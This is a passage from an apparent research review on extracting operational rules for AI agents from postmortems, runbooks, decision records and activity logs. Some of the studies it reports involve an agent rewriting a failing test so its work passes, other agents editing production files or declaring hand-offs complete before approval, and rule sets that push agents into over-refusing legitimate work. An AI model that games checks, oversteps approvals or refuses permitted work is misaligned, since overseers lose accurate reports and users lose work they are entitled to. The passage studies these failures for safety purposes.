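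AgentGuard first turns each trace into a finding, which records the context, the action, its outcome, the stage of work and the supporting evidence. It then turns the finding into a rule with five fields. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent alters a failing test instead of fixing the code. The resulting rule is roughly:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug.
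- **DoNot:** change the test to get around the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **ApplyAt:** changing the project and validating the result.

The next stage merges duplicate rules. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases without forbidding any additional legitimate work. Rules that call for different responses stay separate. Merging reduced 461 findings to 15 rules, each linked to the traces that support it. The agent receives the relevant rules as instructions, and nothing outside the model blocks an action.

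Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent attempted each of the 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
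| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal actions fell substantially and full success rose. Completed legitimate work fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Reviewers credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 of the 300 runs, but in 29 of these the agent also left legitimate work undone. In another 26 runs, the rules prevented legitimate work without improving safety.

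These percentages don't show how often the agent misbehaves in ordinary use, because every task contained a problem planted to provoke abnormal behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The three reviewers agreed closely, but they could see the added instructions in the traces and so knew which runs had the rules. The experiment also didn't compare these rules with 15 sensible ones written by hand, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from studying failures and how much from giving the agent any careful instructions.

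Another limit is that the rules aren't specific to one company. Most software teams would accept, for example, that an agent should diagnose an error before retrying a failed command and should edit only the necessary files. A rule like "tell finance" would be unlikely to emerge from these traces, which all come from work on code repositories.

Over-refusal may come partly from learning from failures. A trace of a bad action shows when the action was wrong, but seldom when it would have been right, so it is little help in filling in the Unless field. The payments postmortem, for example, suggests a When ("before a restart of the primary") and an Instead ("tell finance first"), but not what to do if finance can't be reached during an outage. Records of normal work are a better source of exceptions.

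### Writing a rule straight after the incident

AgentGuard learns from a collection of old failures, whereas *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) adds a new rule as soon as an incident has happened. Developers first write incident rules, which describe in plain English what counts as an incident and how to repair the damage. After each step, the agent checks whether a relevant incident has occurred. If so, it tries to contain the damage and restore a safe state, then abandons the task. Finally, it writes a guardrail rule, which AIR uses to check the agent's plans in later tasks and block any that look likely to cause the same kind of incident.

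The people who write the incident rules have already decided what is wrong, so AIR only has to infer an earlier warning sign, but even that can change what the rule covers. In the paper's example, a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory. The resulting guardrail blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. It would stop harmless copies of ordinary system files and miss copies of sensitive files kept elsewhere.

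With incident rules written by developers, AIR detected over 90% of incidents, and its success rates for repairing damage and preventing recurrence exceeded 95%. The tests covered agents that wrote code, did simulated household tasks or used a web browser, all running GPT-5. When GPT-5 wrote the incident rules too, detection ranged from 84.6% for the coding agent to 96.0% for the household agent. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow, such as one against putting a metal fork in a microwave, which does not cover other dangerous objects. Others were too abstract to apply easily, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire.

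AIR reported no false incidents in 85 safe tasks. However, the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, so many of those runs were a weak test. The count also excludes any legitimate plans that the new guardrails blocked.

### What a set of postmortems can prevent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed one personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks and studied 22 incidents, each with a full postmortem. All were silent failures, in which the system went wrong while its automated checks reported no problem. Each postmortem had to identify a trigger that started the incident, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it.

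In one incident, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail. A logging function wrote the error messages to the same output as the data, and another program stored them as notes. A language model meant to find themes in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the user.

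A rule about the trigger would require the system to clean up malformed characters, and a rule about the amplifier would require it to keep error messages out of the data. Wu made both repairs, among others, but considers the second the crucial one, because new kinds of bad input will always appear, while a system has a limited number of ways to spread them. In the payments case, the same reasoning would favour looking beyond the one restart to whatever allowed a restart to lose data.

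Wu also found that fixing a mistake in one place did not establish a rule against repeating it elsewhere. Two days after someone fixed a missing import in one script, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. When Wu turned lessons into automatic checks across the whole repository, the mistakes they covered had no recorded recurrences by the end of the study.

According to a review of 15 of the incidents, the system's governance checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again. The zero should be interpreted cautiously because Wu selected incidents that had reached production without alerting any automated check, which excluded any that the checks had prevented. In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the incident because nobody had thought to check for that kind of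 problem. Rules inferred from past failures will have similar gaps, since no postmortem exists for a failure that hasn't happened or that nobody has noticed.

This was a single system with one human operator. The operator and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, wrote the postmortems and classified the incidents without independent reviewers, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

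### Hindsight

Researchers who study accidents have long distrusted inferring "someone should have acted differently" from "this went wrong", partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not know did. Someone who reads that the company lost six minutes of payments will find the danger of a lagging replica obvious, but the operator may have seen the replica lag every week without harm.

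The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects more generally to explanations that list what people should have done, because such a list describes events that didn't happen and doesn't explain why people thought their actions were reasonable. If the operator restarted the primary because of an instruction in the runbook, an agent with the same runbook will have the same reason to restart it. Adding a rule against the restart without changing the runbook leaves the agent with conflicting instructions.

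Kayser and Nouioua looked for the cause an ordinary reader would accept for an accident, rather than the true cause, because it reveals what readers expect of drivers. When the aim is to find norms, a judgement made in hindsight is still evidence of what people believe. But hindsight can also create an expectation that nobody had before the accident, and the company might then mistake a new proposal for an established rule. To tell the two apart, it would need evidence from before the incident, such as earlier restarts in which operators checked the replica.

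Hindsight can also produce a rule whose condition nobody can check in time. "Do not restart the primary if payments will be lost" is correct but useless, since the operator didn't know payments would be lost. Dai and Wang keep a rule only if its condition is observable before the action. "Do not restart while the replica is behind" meets this requirement if the agent can read the replica's status. The requirement excludes rules that only someone who knew the outcome could follow, but it doesn't remove hindsight bias.

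### More than one cause

The physician and safety researcher Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents need several faults to combine, so naming one of them as the root cause is a mistake. The car-crash method, however, looks for a single basic anomaly. That suits an insurer deciding which driver was responsible better than it suits a company trying to prevent the next outage.

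People in the same company may also attribute the same failure to different causes. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* describes a three-month study of how 12 engineers used postmortems and related documents. Developers used the term "root cause" twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. Developers used the documents to plan new features, while operations engineers used them more to update documentation. After reading the same payments postmortem, a developer might conclude that the database needs better replication, while an operations engineer might conclude that the runbook needs another step.

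An extraction method can propose a candidate rule for each contributing factor and link all the rules to the incident, as Wu's division into trigger, amplifier and concealer encourages. This produces more candidates to check.

### Authors who protect themselves

Drivers know that the insurer will use their reports to decide who was responsible. Estival and Gayral found that drivers blamed the other driver, unforeseeable circumstances, or both. Some wrote as if the car had acted by itself, with phrases like "my vehicle skids". Others left out the person responsible by using the passive voice or writing that a door opened.

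Kayser and Nouioua didn't consider this a serious problem, because they wanted to find the norms that drivers have in mind, and excuses contain many of them. A driver who claims to have braked immediately believes that a good driver would have done so, which makes the claim good evidence of the norm even if it is false.

But an excuse can also hide a norm. "The replica was lagging" and "We did not check whether the replica was lagging" may describe the same event, but the first presents the lag as a circumstance, like oil on the road, while the second describes a failure to act. The first fits the formula for outside factors, so no duty can be inferred from it, and an author who wants to avoid blame has good reason to prefer it. A reviewer can partly correct for this by asking, for each circumstance in a postmortem, whether anyone was supposed to watch for it.

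### Postmortems without blame

Many software companies try to remove the motive for such excuses. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for blameless postmortems in 2012, saying that engineers who don't fear punishment will explain in detail what they did and what they knew at the time. Some of the postmortem templates that companies submitted for the research in *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* include a reminder of this principle. A team that follows it will avoid phrases like "should have", which are among the clearest signs of a broken norm.

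The team may write down more useful information in their place. In the organization from the three-month study, discussions concentrated on what people had believed about the system, where their beliefs differed and what pressures they were under. The ability part of the formula requires this information. In one case, a customer-support team was receiving many security problems but had no way to contact the security engineers, and a security incident followed. The company set up a channel between the teams and later provided training. It would be wrong to infer from the incident that the support staff had broken a duty to report the problems, because such a duty makes sense only once a channel exists.

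Blameless postmortems also usually list follow-up work, and an item on the list can state a rule almost outright, for example "add a message to finance to the restart procedure". In an industry survey, 91% of respondents considered collecting such items the core purpose of their post-incident meetings. But *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* also describes a typical meeting in which people propose these items near the end of the hour, after someone asks how to make sure the incident never happens again. Everyone nods at expensive ideas they would laugh at elsewhere, and some items are never carried out. A follow-up item is therefore good evidence of what a team wanted just after an incident, but an extractor should check whether the team carried it out before treating it as a norm.

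## Reading runbooks and decision records for unstated rules

Runbooks and decision records seldom describe what happened when somebody broke a rule, as postmortems do, so a reader has to infer their unstated rules from what the author took for granted.

### What a procedure leaves out

To carry out a list of steps safely, an operator needs to know what must be true before each step, which steps depend on earlier ones, who may act, and when to stop. Experienced operators supply most of this themselves, often without noticing.

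*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta et al., 2025) gives an example from a clinic's standard operating procedure (SOP), the usual name for a runbook outside software. Staff must verify a patient's insurance three to seven days before the appointment, and a later step requires them to verify insurance information before check-in. The procedure doesn't explain how to verify it or why staff should do so twice. The second check may be meant to catch lapsed cover, or just typing errors. An agent might take it for a duplicate and skip it.

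Who may act can depend on facts outside the procedure. *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Schlette, 2023) reports interviews with nine security professionals about playbooks, as runbooks are often called in their field. One explained that only staff in the United States could handle incidents affecting US military contracts, a rule nobody could infer from a step like "investigate headers".

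It is also easy to misjudge when to stop. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied troubleshooting guides at Microsoft and point out in *StepFly* that reaching the end of a guide doesn't mean the problem is solved, because the guide may not cover it. The operations assistant in *SiriusHelper* (2026) uses procedures in which every investigation step includes the observation that decides whether to continue or stop.

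Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, tried to count such gaps. One of their procedures covers expenses under $250 and excludes those over $250, but has no rule for exactly $250. A language model turned three procedures of 21 to 44 lines into instructions for an agent, a developer corrected the instructions, and the system extracted the knowledge behind the corrections. It found 12 to 15 items per procedure, a mixture of clarifications, exceptions, company policies and technical details. The procedures grew to between 2 and 3.5 times their original length, even though the technical details went into a separate file.

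Those items came from the developer, not from the procedures. A program can detect that a procedure has no rule for exactly $250, but somebody at the company has to decide what the rule is. The system therefore looks for missing triggers, inputs, decision rules, outputs and error handling, and generates a question about each gap. The answers seem to stay useful when procedures change. When the researchers revised their procedures in three ways, the knowledge already collected covered 79.5% of the new gaps.

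The paper's headline result is weaker because it compares two ways of prompting the language model that judged whether regenerated instructions matched the developer's version. The share that matched rose from 12% to 58%, but it was 29% when the judge had the extracted knowledge without a report from an earlier stage of the analysis.

Asking people doesn't recover everything either. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), agents that questioned a customer recovered 60% of the facts withheld from them at the start. Of the facts the customer disclosed, 21.2% were missing from the final document.

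### Necessary steps and customary ones

Each step in a runbook is a means to an end. Making every step an obligation and requiring the written order is the simplest way to turn a runbook into rules, but it is usually a misreading. If the queries recover while the operator is still logging in, nobody has a duty to restart the primary, and doing so would be a mistake.

The order of the steps may not matter either. Mao and colleagues examined 92 guides from nine teams and found that about 46% contained steps that could run at the same time. One guide, for drops in a service's availability, lists three independent checks in this order: a known error, a recent code change, and a fault in another service that the affected one depends on. In about 73% of the incidents associated with this guide, the cause was the other service, which is checked last. A rule that made an agent follow the written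 order would delay the diagnosis in most of those incidents.

Rewriting seven guides so that independent steps could run in parallel reduced diagnosis time by 33% to 71%. Engineers had to identify those steps, because doing so required knowledge of the systems that was missing from the guides.

Some orderings do matter. For example, restoring a hacked computer before collecting evidence from it can destroy that evidence. A useful test is to ask what would go wrong if someone skipped or moved a step. The step is necessary if a later one uses its result, if leaving it out risks harm that is hard to reverse, or if a law or contract requires it. Otherwise it is probably customary, and enforcing it will mostly hinder the work.

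### What the runbook's author took for granted

The 2023 payments runbook contains the line "If queries hang for more than five minutes, restart the primary." This line omits at least seven things that the reader has to fill in.

| Left unstated | What the author probably assumed | Evidence in the company's other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries | Payment queries in general, not one slow report | None |
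| Why they hang | The operator has ruled out causes that a restart won't fix, such as a network fault | None |
| State of the replica | It has caught up with the primary | The 2024 postmortem, in which it had not |
| Who may restart | The engineer on duty, using the access issued for that job | None |
| Who must know | Colleagues whose work depends on the database | The postmortem, and the messages to finance before 14 of 15 restarts |
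| When to stop | After one restart; if queries hang again, call someone | None |
| The system itself | Payments run on the old pair of servers | The 2025 decision record, which moves them to a new cluster |

Four of the seven have no support in the other sources. A language model could fill them in sensibly because it was trained on many other companies' runbooks, but the result would be common industry practice, not necessarily this company's rule. It is better to ask an engineer about these four.

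An up-to-date replica is necessary, at least on the old servers, because the company lost payments when the replica was behind. The five-minute wait looks customary, since nothing in the sources suggests that restarting after four minutes would do harm. The author may have just picked a round number.

### Agents that carry out written procedures

Mao and colleagues also had four annotators check the 92 guides line by line for flaws. Clarity problems made up 37.4% of the flaws, most often a step that didn't describe its action or a condition that nobody could measure. Another 27.2% involved database queries, many of which had a hard-coded value, such as a time range, that the engineer needed to replace. Missing or unexplained data accounted for 20.4%, layout for 9.9%, and unclear or wrong next steps for 5.1%.

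Their system, StepFly, tackles these flaws before an incident. A language model marks likely flaws and engineers revise the guide. The model then converts the guide into a graph of its steps, with the conditions for moving from one to the next, and the guide's authors check the graph. The model's F1 score was 99.4% for identifying the steps and 93.5% for the connections between them. It got 91.8% of the conditions right, and its errors were mostly oversimplifications. During an incident, a scheduler uses the graph to decide which steps can start, and gives each agent one step at a time.

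With GPT-4.1, StepFly followed the right path to the right diagnosis in 94% of runs on 80 past incidents, compared with 71% for a standard agent design. However, experienced engineers had first revised all 15 guides, and both systems used the revised versions. The comparison therefore shows that the design helps, but not how well either system would perform with the original guides. StepFly also mostly reads data, and an engineer reviews its conclusions before anyone changes anything, whereas an agent that restarts a database by itself lacks these protections.

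Earlier Microsoft-style guides posed a more basic problem for *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*

An agent in a 2024 study consistently solved a simple incident that one guide covered, but for some complex incidents, no single guide gave clear steps.

Nandi and colleagues' benchmark, SOP-Bench, has more than 1,800 tasks based on procedures that a language model wrote and experts checked. In 2025, two agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites later results of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It proposes that the main obstacle is how specific the instructions are, not how complex the procedure is.

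A different benchmark with almost the same name, *SOPBench* (2025), tests whether agents follow procedures and constraints while using tools. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports a best score of 73.1, by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers classed 78.57% of the labelled failures as procedural, but an agent can also fail to follow a complete procedure, and none of these studies measured what share of failures came from gaps in the documents. One indirect clue is that a Qwen model's score rose from 52.8 to 66.3 when it received a reusable procedure that the researchers had optimised using the results of earlier attempts.

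Writing a precondition down doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *SLBench* (2026), agents still broke rules in five cases after the researchers added a clarification. One edited production files before testing the change in staging, and another declared a hand-off complete before the reviewer approved it. A company also can't rely on agents to ask about what is missing. On the 69 operations tasks in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents tended to guess when the target of an instruction was unclear, and were barely more cautious when a mistake could do more damage.

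### Rules for security incidents

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, de Meneses and colleagues (2026) check security incident response plans against rules about order and approval. They wrote the rules by hand, drawing on research into incident response. One rule requires containment when an incident shows a particular sign of remote control. Another requires staff to collect evidence before restoring a computer, and a third requires approval for the restoration. An audit of 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team then suggested a fourth rule, that isolating a computer also needs approval. The researchers added it only after reviewing it themselves.

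GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each proposed a plan for every incident, once with the rules in the prompt and once without. A separate program then checked the plans. It adds required actions and missing prerequisites, and removes actions that lack the necessary approval. For example, if a plan consists only of restoring a computer, the program adds evidence collection and removes the restoration.

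Without the rules in the prompt, 36% of Claude's plans and 54% of GPT's broke at least one rule. With the rules, GPT's figure fell to 47%, but Claude's rose to 87%. The checker removed 466 actions, 431 of which were restorations.

These violations may be less serious than they sound. The models chose from five actions, and asking for approval was not one of them. In its main setting, the checker treated an action as prohibited if the required approval was missing from the record, so a plan that an analyst might read as "restore the computer once the manager agrees" counted as a violation. In an alternative setting, the checker left such actions for a person to approve.

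Barbieri and colleagues also report that the checker removed no action that analysts had taken in the same incidents. But the analysts' records contained no restorations, so removing restorations could not have affected this measure. The rules on containment and on collecting evidence first were never triggered, so the main experiment didn't test a rule about order.

### What a rejected alternative rules out

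Decision records commonly follow a template by the software architect Michael Nygard. The context field describes the situation and the pressures on the team, and the decision field states the choice. The consequences field covers what will become easier or harder, and may include new duties. The status field gives the decision's current state, such as proposed, accepted or superseded.

Many records also mention alternatives that the team rejected, and these can imply prohibitions. Suppose the payments company's 2025 record mentions that the team rejected a proposal to run finance's monthly reports on the new cluster because the reports would slow down payments. An agent that ran the reports there would undo that decision, even though nobody wrote "do not run reports on the payments cluster".

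The reason limits the prohibition to heavy queries, so it hardly applies to one that takes a tenth of a second. If the team had instead rejected the proposal because the reporting software was too expensive that year, the record would imply no lasting prohibition. An extractor that keeps the rejected option but drops the reason can't tell these cases apart.

Status labels also need careful reading. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) found 20 different status labels in 980 records from 109 open-source projects. For the analysis, the researchers grouped "proposed" and "work in progress" with "accepted", and excluded "draft" and "superseded". That grouping would be too broad for constraining an agent, because a proposal doesn't yet bind anyone.

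### Recovering decisions with language models

Teams leave many decisions unrecorded. Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Context Matters*, cites a study of open-source projects in which many teams started a collection of decision records and soon abandoned it. Programs can look for the missing decisions in issue trackers and version histories. RecovAr, an earlier tool that Su and colleagues cite, recovered decisions from these sources in two projects with 77% precision and 75% recall.

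da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, used several cooperating language-model agents to extract decisions from meeting transcripts, where people mix them with unrelated talk and may never state them outright. In a small test with five real transcripts, the system captured most of the decisions that experts had identified, and its output was more stable than that of a single prompt.

Vaidhyanathan studied a different task, where a model generates a decision record using earlier decisions as context. This can save an architect some writing, but the record may describe a plausible decision that nobody made. A rule taken from a generated record therefore needs a source outside that record, such as a meeting transcript or an architect's confirmation.

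Su and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a project's code complied with its recorded decisions. On a sample of 305 decisions that people had checked, the best model, Marco-o1, was right 91% of the time. It did worse on decisions where compliance can't be judged from code alone, correctly identifying only 69% of them. These include decisions about how a team works, and are close to the norms that an operations agent needs. In the 92 cases with a wrong answer, the most common problem was misreading the decision's meaning or logic (45%), followed by missing context (28%), gaps in technical knowledge (18%) and overgeneralization or unsupported inference (9%). The models had at most 15 billion parameters, so current frontier models might well do better, though they would still lack any context that nobody recorded.

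### Work as written and work as done

The main objection to all of this is that even a faithful reading of a procedure can describe work that nobody does. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, the job as managers and procedure writers picture it, from work-as-done. In his view, people constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have, and these adjustments explain both why it usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Trade unions have long exploited the difference with the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees slow the work down by following every written rule.

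Direct measurements of how analysts' actions during incident response differ from their playbooks are hard to find. Barbieri and colleagues cite *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette et al., 2024) for the claim that analysts systematically depart from playbook steps. That study, which also appears in Schlette's dissertation, analysed 1,221 published playbooks, a survey of 147 people and the nine interviews, but it didn't compare what analysts did with what their playbooks prescribed.

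It does give reasons to expect a difference. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they used playbooks from outside their organization, and all of those respondents had modified them. About half gave compliance as a reason for having playbooks, and a document written to satisfy an auditor may make the work look more orderly than it is. One interviewee said responders sometimes have to act without explicit permission. Even if an extractor read an approval step in that person's playbook correctly, it would produce a rule that experienced staff break, perhaps with their managers' consent.

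Practice should not always override the written rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, described how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the rocket seals that they had first considered abnormal, because earlier flights had survived it. She called this the normalization of deviance. If operators at the payments company routinely restart the primary after two minutes, they may have learned that waiting longer doesn't help, or may have been lucky so far.

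## Inferring rules from repeated practice

The payments company's ticket log contains no instruction to tell finance about a restart, but operators told finance in 14 of 15 cases. Norm mining from behaviour infers rules from records like this. A log shows what people regularly did, but not which of those actions others expected of them. For example, every operator logs in to the server before restarting it, but nobody would call that a rule.

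In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) points out that learning from large amounts of data or by trial and error doesn't guarantee exactly what a system has learned. A company would face this problem if it skipped the rules and trained an agent to imitate its past operators.

### Learning from sanctions

A sanction is a reaction that punishes or discourages a breach, such as a fine or an angry message. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) treats sanctions as what distinguishes a norm from a convention. The paper simulates a park where visitors walk around, eat and sometimes litter, and where a few visitors scold those who litter. A newcomer sees the scolding but doesn't know the reason for it.

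Their algorithm for prohibitions takes a record of everyone's actions and a list of the actions that count as sanctions. It collects the few actions that came just before each sanction, counts how often each action occurs in these episodes, and keeps those above a threshold. It then combines the remaining actions into pairs and longer sequences and counts again. The output is a list of candidate prohibitions. This method is a form of association-rule mining, which finds things that tend to occur together, such as products that customers buy on the same shopping trip.

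In a worked example, eating and littering occurred in all ten episodes, and walking in four. At a threshold of 50% of episodes, the candidates were eating, littering, eating then littering, and littering then eating. Raising the threshold to 100% removed only littering then eating. The counts couldn't be used to tell whether people objected to the eating or the littering, so a newcomer would have to ask another visitor about each candidate. In one simulation with 100 visitors, four of whom punished littering, everyone had identified the norm by round 91 when they could ask only the punishers, and by round 7 when they could ask anyone who already knew it.

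The algorithm doesn't use episodes without a sanction, although these could have ruled out eating as the violation if visitors who ate without littering were left alone. A companion algorithm for obligations does use them, because an omission leaves no action to count. In a simulated restaurant, it might find that all the scolded customers had paid and then left. It then searches the episodes without scolding for longer sequences that include the same actions. If it finds "pay, tip, leave", tipping becomes a candidate obligation.

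Telling finance is an obligation too. If finance complained after "log in, restart" but not after "log in, message finance, restart", this algorithm could propose the message as a candidate. But the log contains only one restart without a message, so the algorithm would have at most one such complaint to learn from. A program would also have to recognise the complaint as a sanction, and in an office it may be as mild as "could you ping us first next time?" Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that recognising sanctions is difficult and assume that their simulated visitors can already do it.

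### Learning from people who comply

When most people follow the norms, there are few sanctions to observe, so *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) compares what people did with what they could have done. Its algorithm takes a set of observed runs, each a record of someone pursuing a goal, and a library of the plans available to everyone. For each run, it infers which plan the person followed and lists the other plans that would have achieved the same goal.

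The update works by elimination. Every possible obligation starts as a candidate, but a step remains one only if it occurs in every run with the same goal. A step becomes a candidate prohibition if it belongs to an alternative plan and people avoided it, but a single run that includes it rules the prohibition out. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, the program will propose that travelling via London is prohibited. The program outputs the obligations and prohibitions that remain.

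This version assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm. In the payments log, the one restart without a message would permanently eliminate the obligation to tell finance. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each candidate and accepts those whose ratio exceeds a threshold, so 14 to 1 could be enough. (The published pseudocode never increases the count against an obligation, which is presumably an oversight, because the accompanying text describes such a count.)

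Both versions would propose logging in as an obligation, since every run includes it. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise this problem, noting that people may always take a step because they have no alternative or because the alternatives are worse, as when drivers avoid a road full of potholes. The two researchers haven't evaluated the algorithm in detail, but they mention an unpublished test of a simpler version on a simulated road network. That version identified the norms when everyone complied, but proposed many false obligations when it was given only a few runs.

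### Updating the odds

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues consider the counting version too memory-intensive for any reasonably sized problem. Their own method learns from both compliance and sanctions. It takes observed action sequences with any sanctions marked, the plans people could have followed, and a list of candidate norms. It also needs estimates of how often people notice a breach, punish one they have noticed, and punish someone for an unrelated reason.

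The program compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, and updates the odds after every observation:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The program calculates one for the actions and another for the sanctions, and multiplies the odds by both. The result is the odds of each candidate norm against there being no norm. Cranefield and colleagues use odds because a company can have several norms at once, so the candidates' probabilities needn't add up to one. In their simulations, the method needed fewer observations than earlier methods.

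The payments log can serve as an example. Suppose that operators would tell finance before 95% of restarts if there were a norm, and before 50% if there were none. The log has 14 restarts with a message and one without:

P(log | norm) = 0.95¹⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0244

P(log | no norm) = 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000305

likelihood ratio ≈ 800

Someone who had put the odds of such a norm at 1 to 100 should now put them at about 8 to 1.

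However, this result depends heavily on the 50%, which is a guess. Operators might tell finance about most restarts out of politeness, or because they are already talking to finance about the hanging queries.

| Share of restarts with a message if there is no norm | Likelihood ratio for the norm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 800 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 1 |

The log is weak evidence at 80% and no evidence at 95%. The calculation also assumes the 15 restarts are independent. If one operator did 12 of them, the log may mostly reflect that person's habit.

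### Norm, habit or default

Frequency alone can't distinguish a norm from a habit or a default setting. Suppose finance received a message about 14 of 15 restarts. Operators may have been following a norm, or the form they use to request a restart may send the message unless someone unticks a box. A longer log wouldn't help, because the frequency would be the same under either explanation.

When a restart happens without the usual message to finance, the reaction can help show whether a norm requires the message. Suppose that, if there is a norm, finance notices 80% of breaches and complains about half of those, so that 40% of breaches lead to a complaint. If there is no norm, finance might still complain after 2% of unannounced restarts for some other reason. A single complaint then multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, whether the alternative explanation is a habit or the form.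 Silence is weaker evidence against a norm, multiplying the odds by 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.6. These percentages are invented, but one complaint can clearly be stronger evidence than many uneventful restarts.

The postmortem may contain such a reaction. If it describes the restart that had no message, somebody considered the omission worth recording. An apology from the operator would also be good evidence, since people rarely apologise for departing from a default setting. The wording of the messages can also help, because a form would probably produce identical wording every time. If operators wrote to finance by hand while the form was out of service, they evidently thought finance should know.

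Even if the form explains the pattern, the company can't ignore it. An agent that restarts the database from the command line bypasses the form, so finance isn't notified. Nobody needed a rule about notifying finance while the software sent the messages, but the company may need one now. If so, someone should adopt it as a new rule, because the log doesn't show that it already existed.

### Norms between countries

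The confusion between norms and habits also affects a much larger study. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applied the Bayesian method to international politics. The researchers used one year of events between pairs of governments from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. The events were sorted into 20 types, such as "consult", "threaten" and "fight". The researchers linked events that appeared in the same news reports and obtained 513,906 sequences.

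Their candidates were 1,640 simple obligations and prohibitions, such as "if another country consults you, consult it in return". They had no library of government plans, so they trained a statistical model to predict the next event in a sequence and used it to represent behaviour without norms. For each candidate, the program estimated from the data how often countries complied and how often others punished a breach. It then used these estimates to adjust the model's predictions and added up the evidence from every sequence.

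The program ranked 173 of the candidate norms above no norm, of which 157 were obligations and 16 were prohibitions. An unconditional obligation to consult the other country ranked first, though countries complied with it only 22.5% of the time. The obligation to consult in return ranked second, and countries complied with it 49.7% of the time.

A norm that countries break more than three quarters of the time can still score well, because the program learns the compliance rate from the data and doesn't require a high one. The norm only has to improve on the baseline model's predictions, and it may do so because some diplomatic exchanges involve consultation and others don't. A statistical test supports the improvement. The researchers generated 58 artificial datasets from the baseline model, and adding the top norm didn't improve the fit in any of them. The test shows that the baseline model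 missed a pattern in the real data, but not that governments felt obliged to consult one another.

Murali and colleagues distinguish normal from normative behaviour, and argue that their results may be normative because sanctions occurred for all the norms they inferred. But only about 1% of breaches of the top norm drew a sanction. The program also counted any later disapproval, rejection or reduced relations in the right direction as a sanction, without checking what had prompted it. A government that criticised another over a border dispute could therefore appear to be punishing it for a failure to consult. The researchers call the study a first step and want social scientists to check the results.

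### How RepoNorm looks for counterexamples

A software repository contains a project's code, tests, documents and change history, which makes it a richer source of evidence than a log of events. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that searches a repository for evidence of norms. It does so before an agent starts any particular task, so the agent can reuse the norms for later tasks.

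RepoNorm describes each norm by its behaviour, scope (the files it governs), condition and exception. It stores the evidence separately because evidence can come from outside the scope, such as a test that supports a norm about the code it tests.

There are two channels for finding candidates. The explicit channel extracts stated rules, such as "For new tests, use pytest", from contribution guides, configuration files and similar sources. The implicit channel infers conventions from the code. He and colleagues illustrate it with Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Jinja has functions called filters, some of which take a list of items and return a single value. The channel works as follows:

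1. **Observe.** A language model reads pieces of code and describes what they do. It notices that the filters "first" and "random" both return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty.
2. **Propose.** The model suggests a norm: filters that reduce a list to a single value return "undefined" for an empty list.
3. **Enumerate.** The program finds every function in the file of filters and selects all of them, or a sample, for inspection. Each one counts as support, a counterexample, ineligible or unknown.
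4. **Look for counterexamples.** "First", "last", "random", "min" and "max" support the norm. "Sum" does not, because it normally returns zero for an empty list, and neither does "join", which returns an empty piece of text.
5. **Refine once.** The model narrows the norm to filters that select an item from the list. This excludes "sum" and "join", and the program checks the new version against the code.

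The third step lists all the functions, including those that don't fit the norm. The model proposed the norm after seeing two functions that fit it, and a search for only similar functions would find more support. RepoNorm also accounts for shared code. "Min" and "max" use the same helper function, so their agreement isn't evidence that two programmers independently made the same choice. The 12 restarts would call for the same caution because one operator performed them all.

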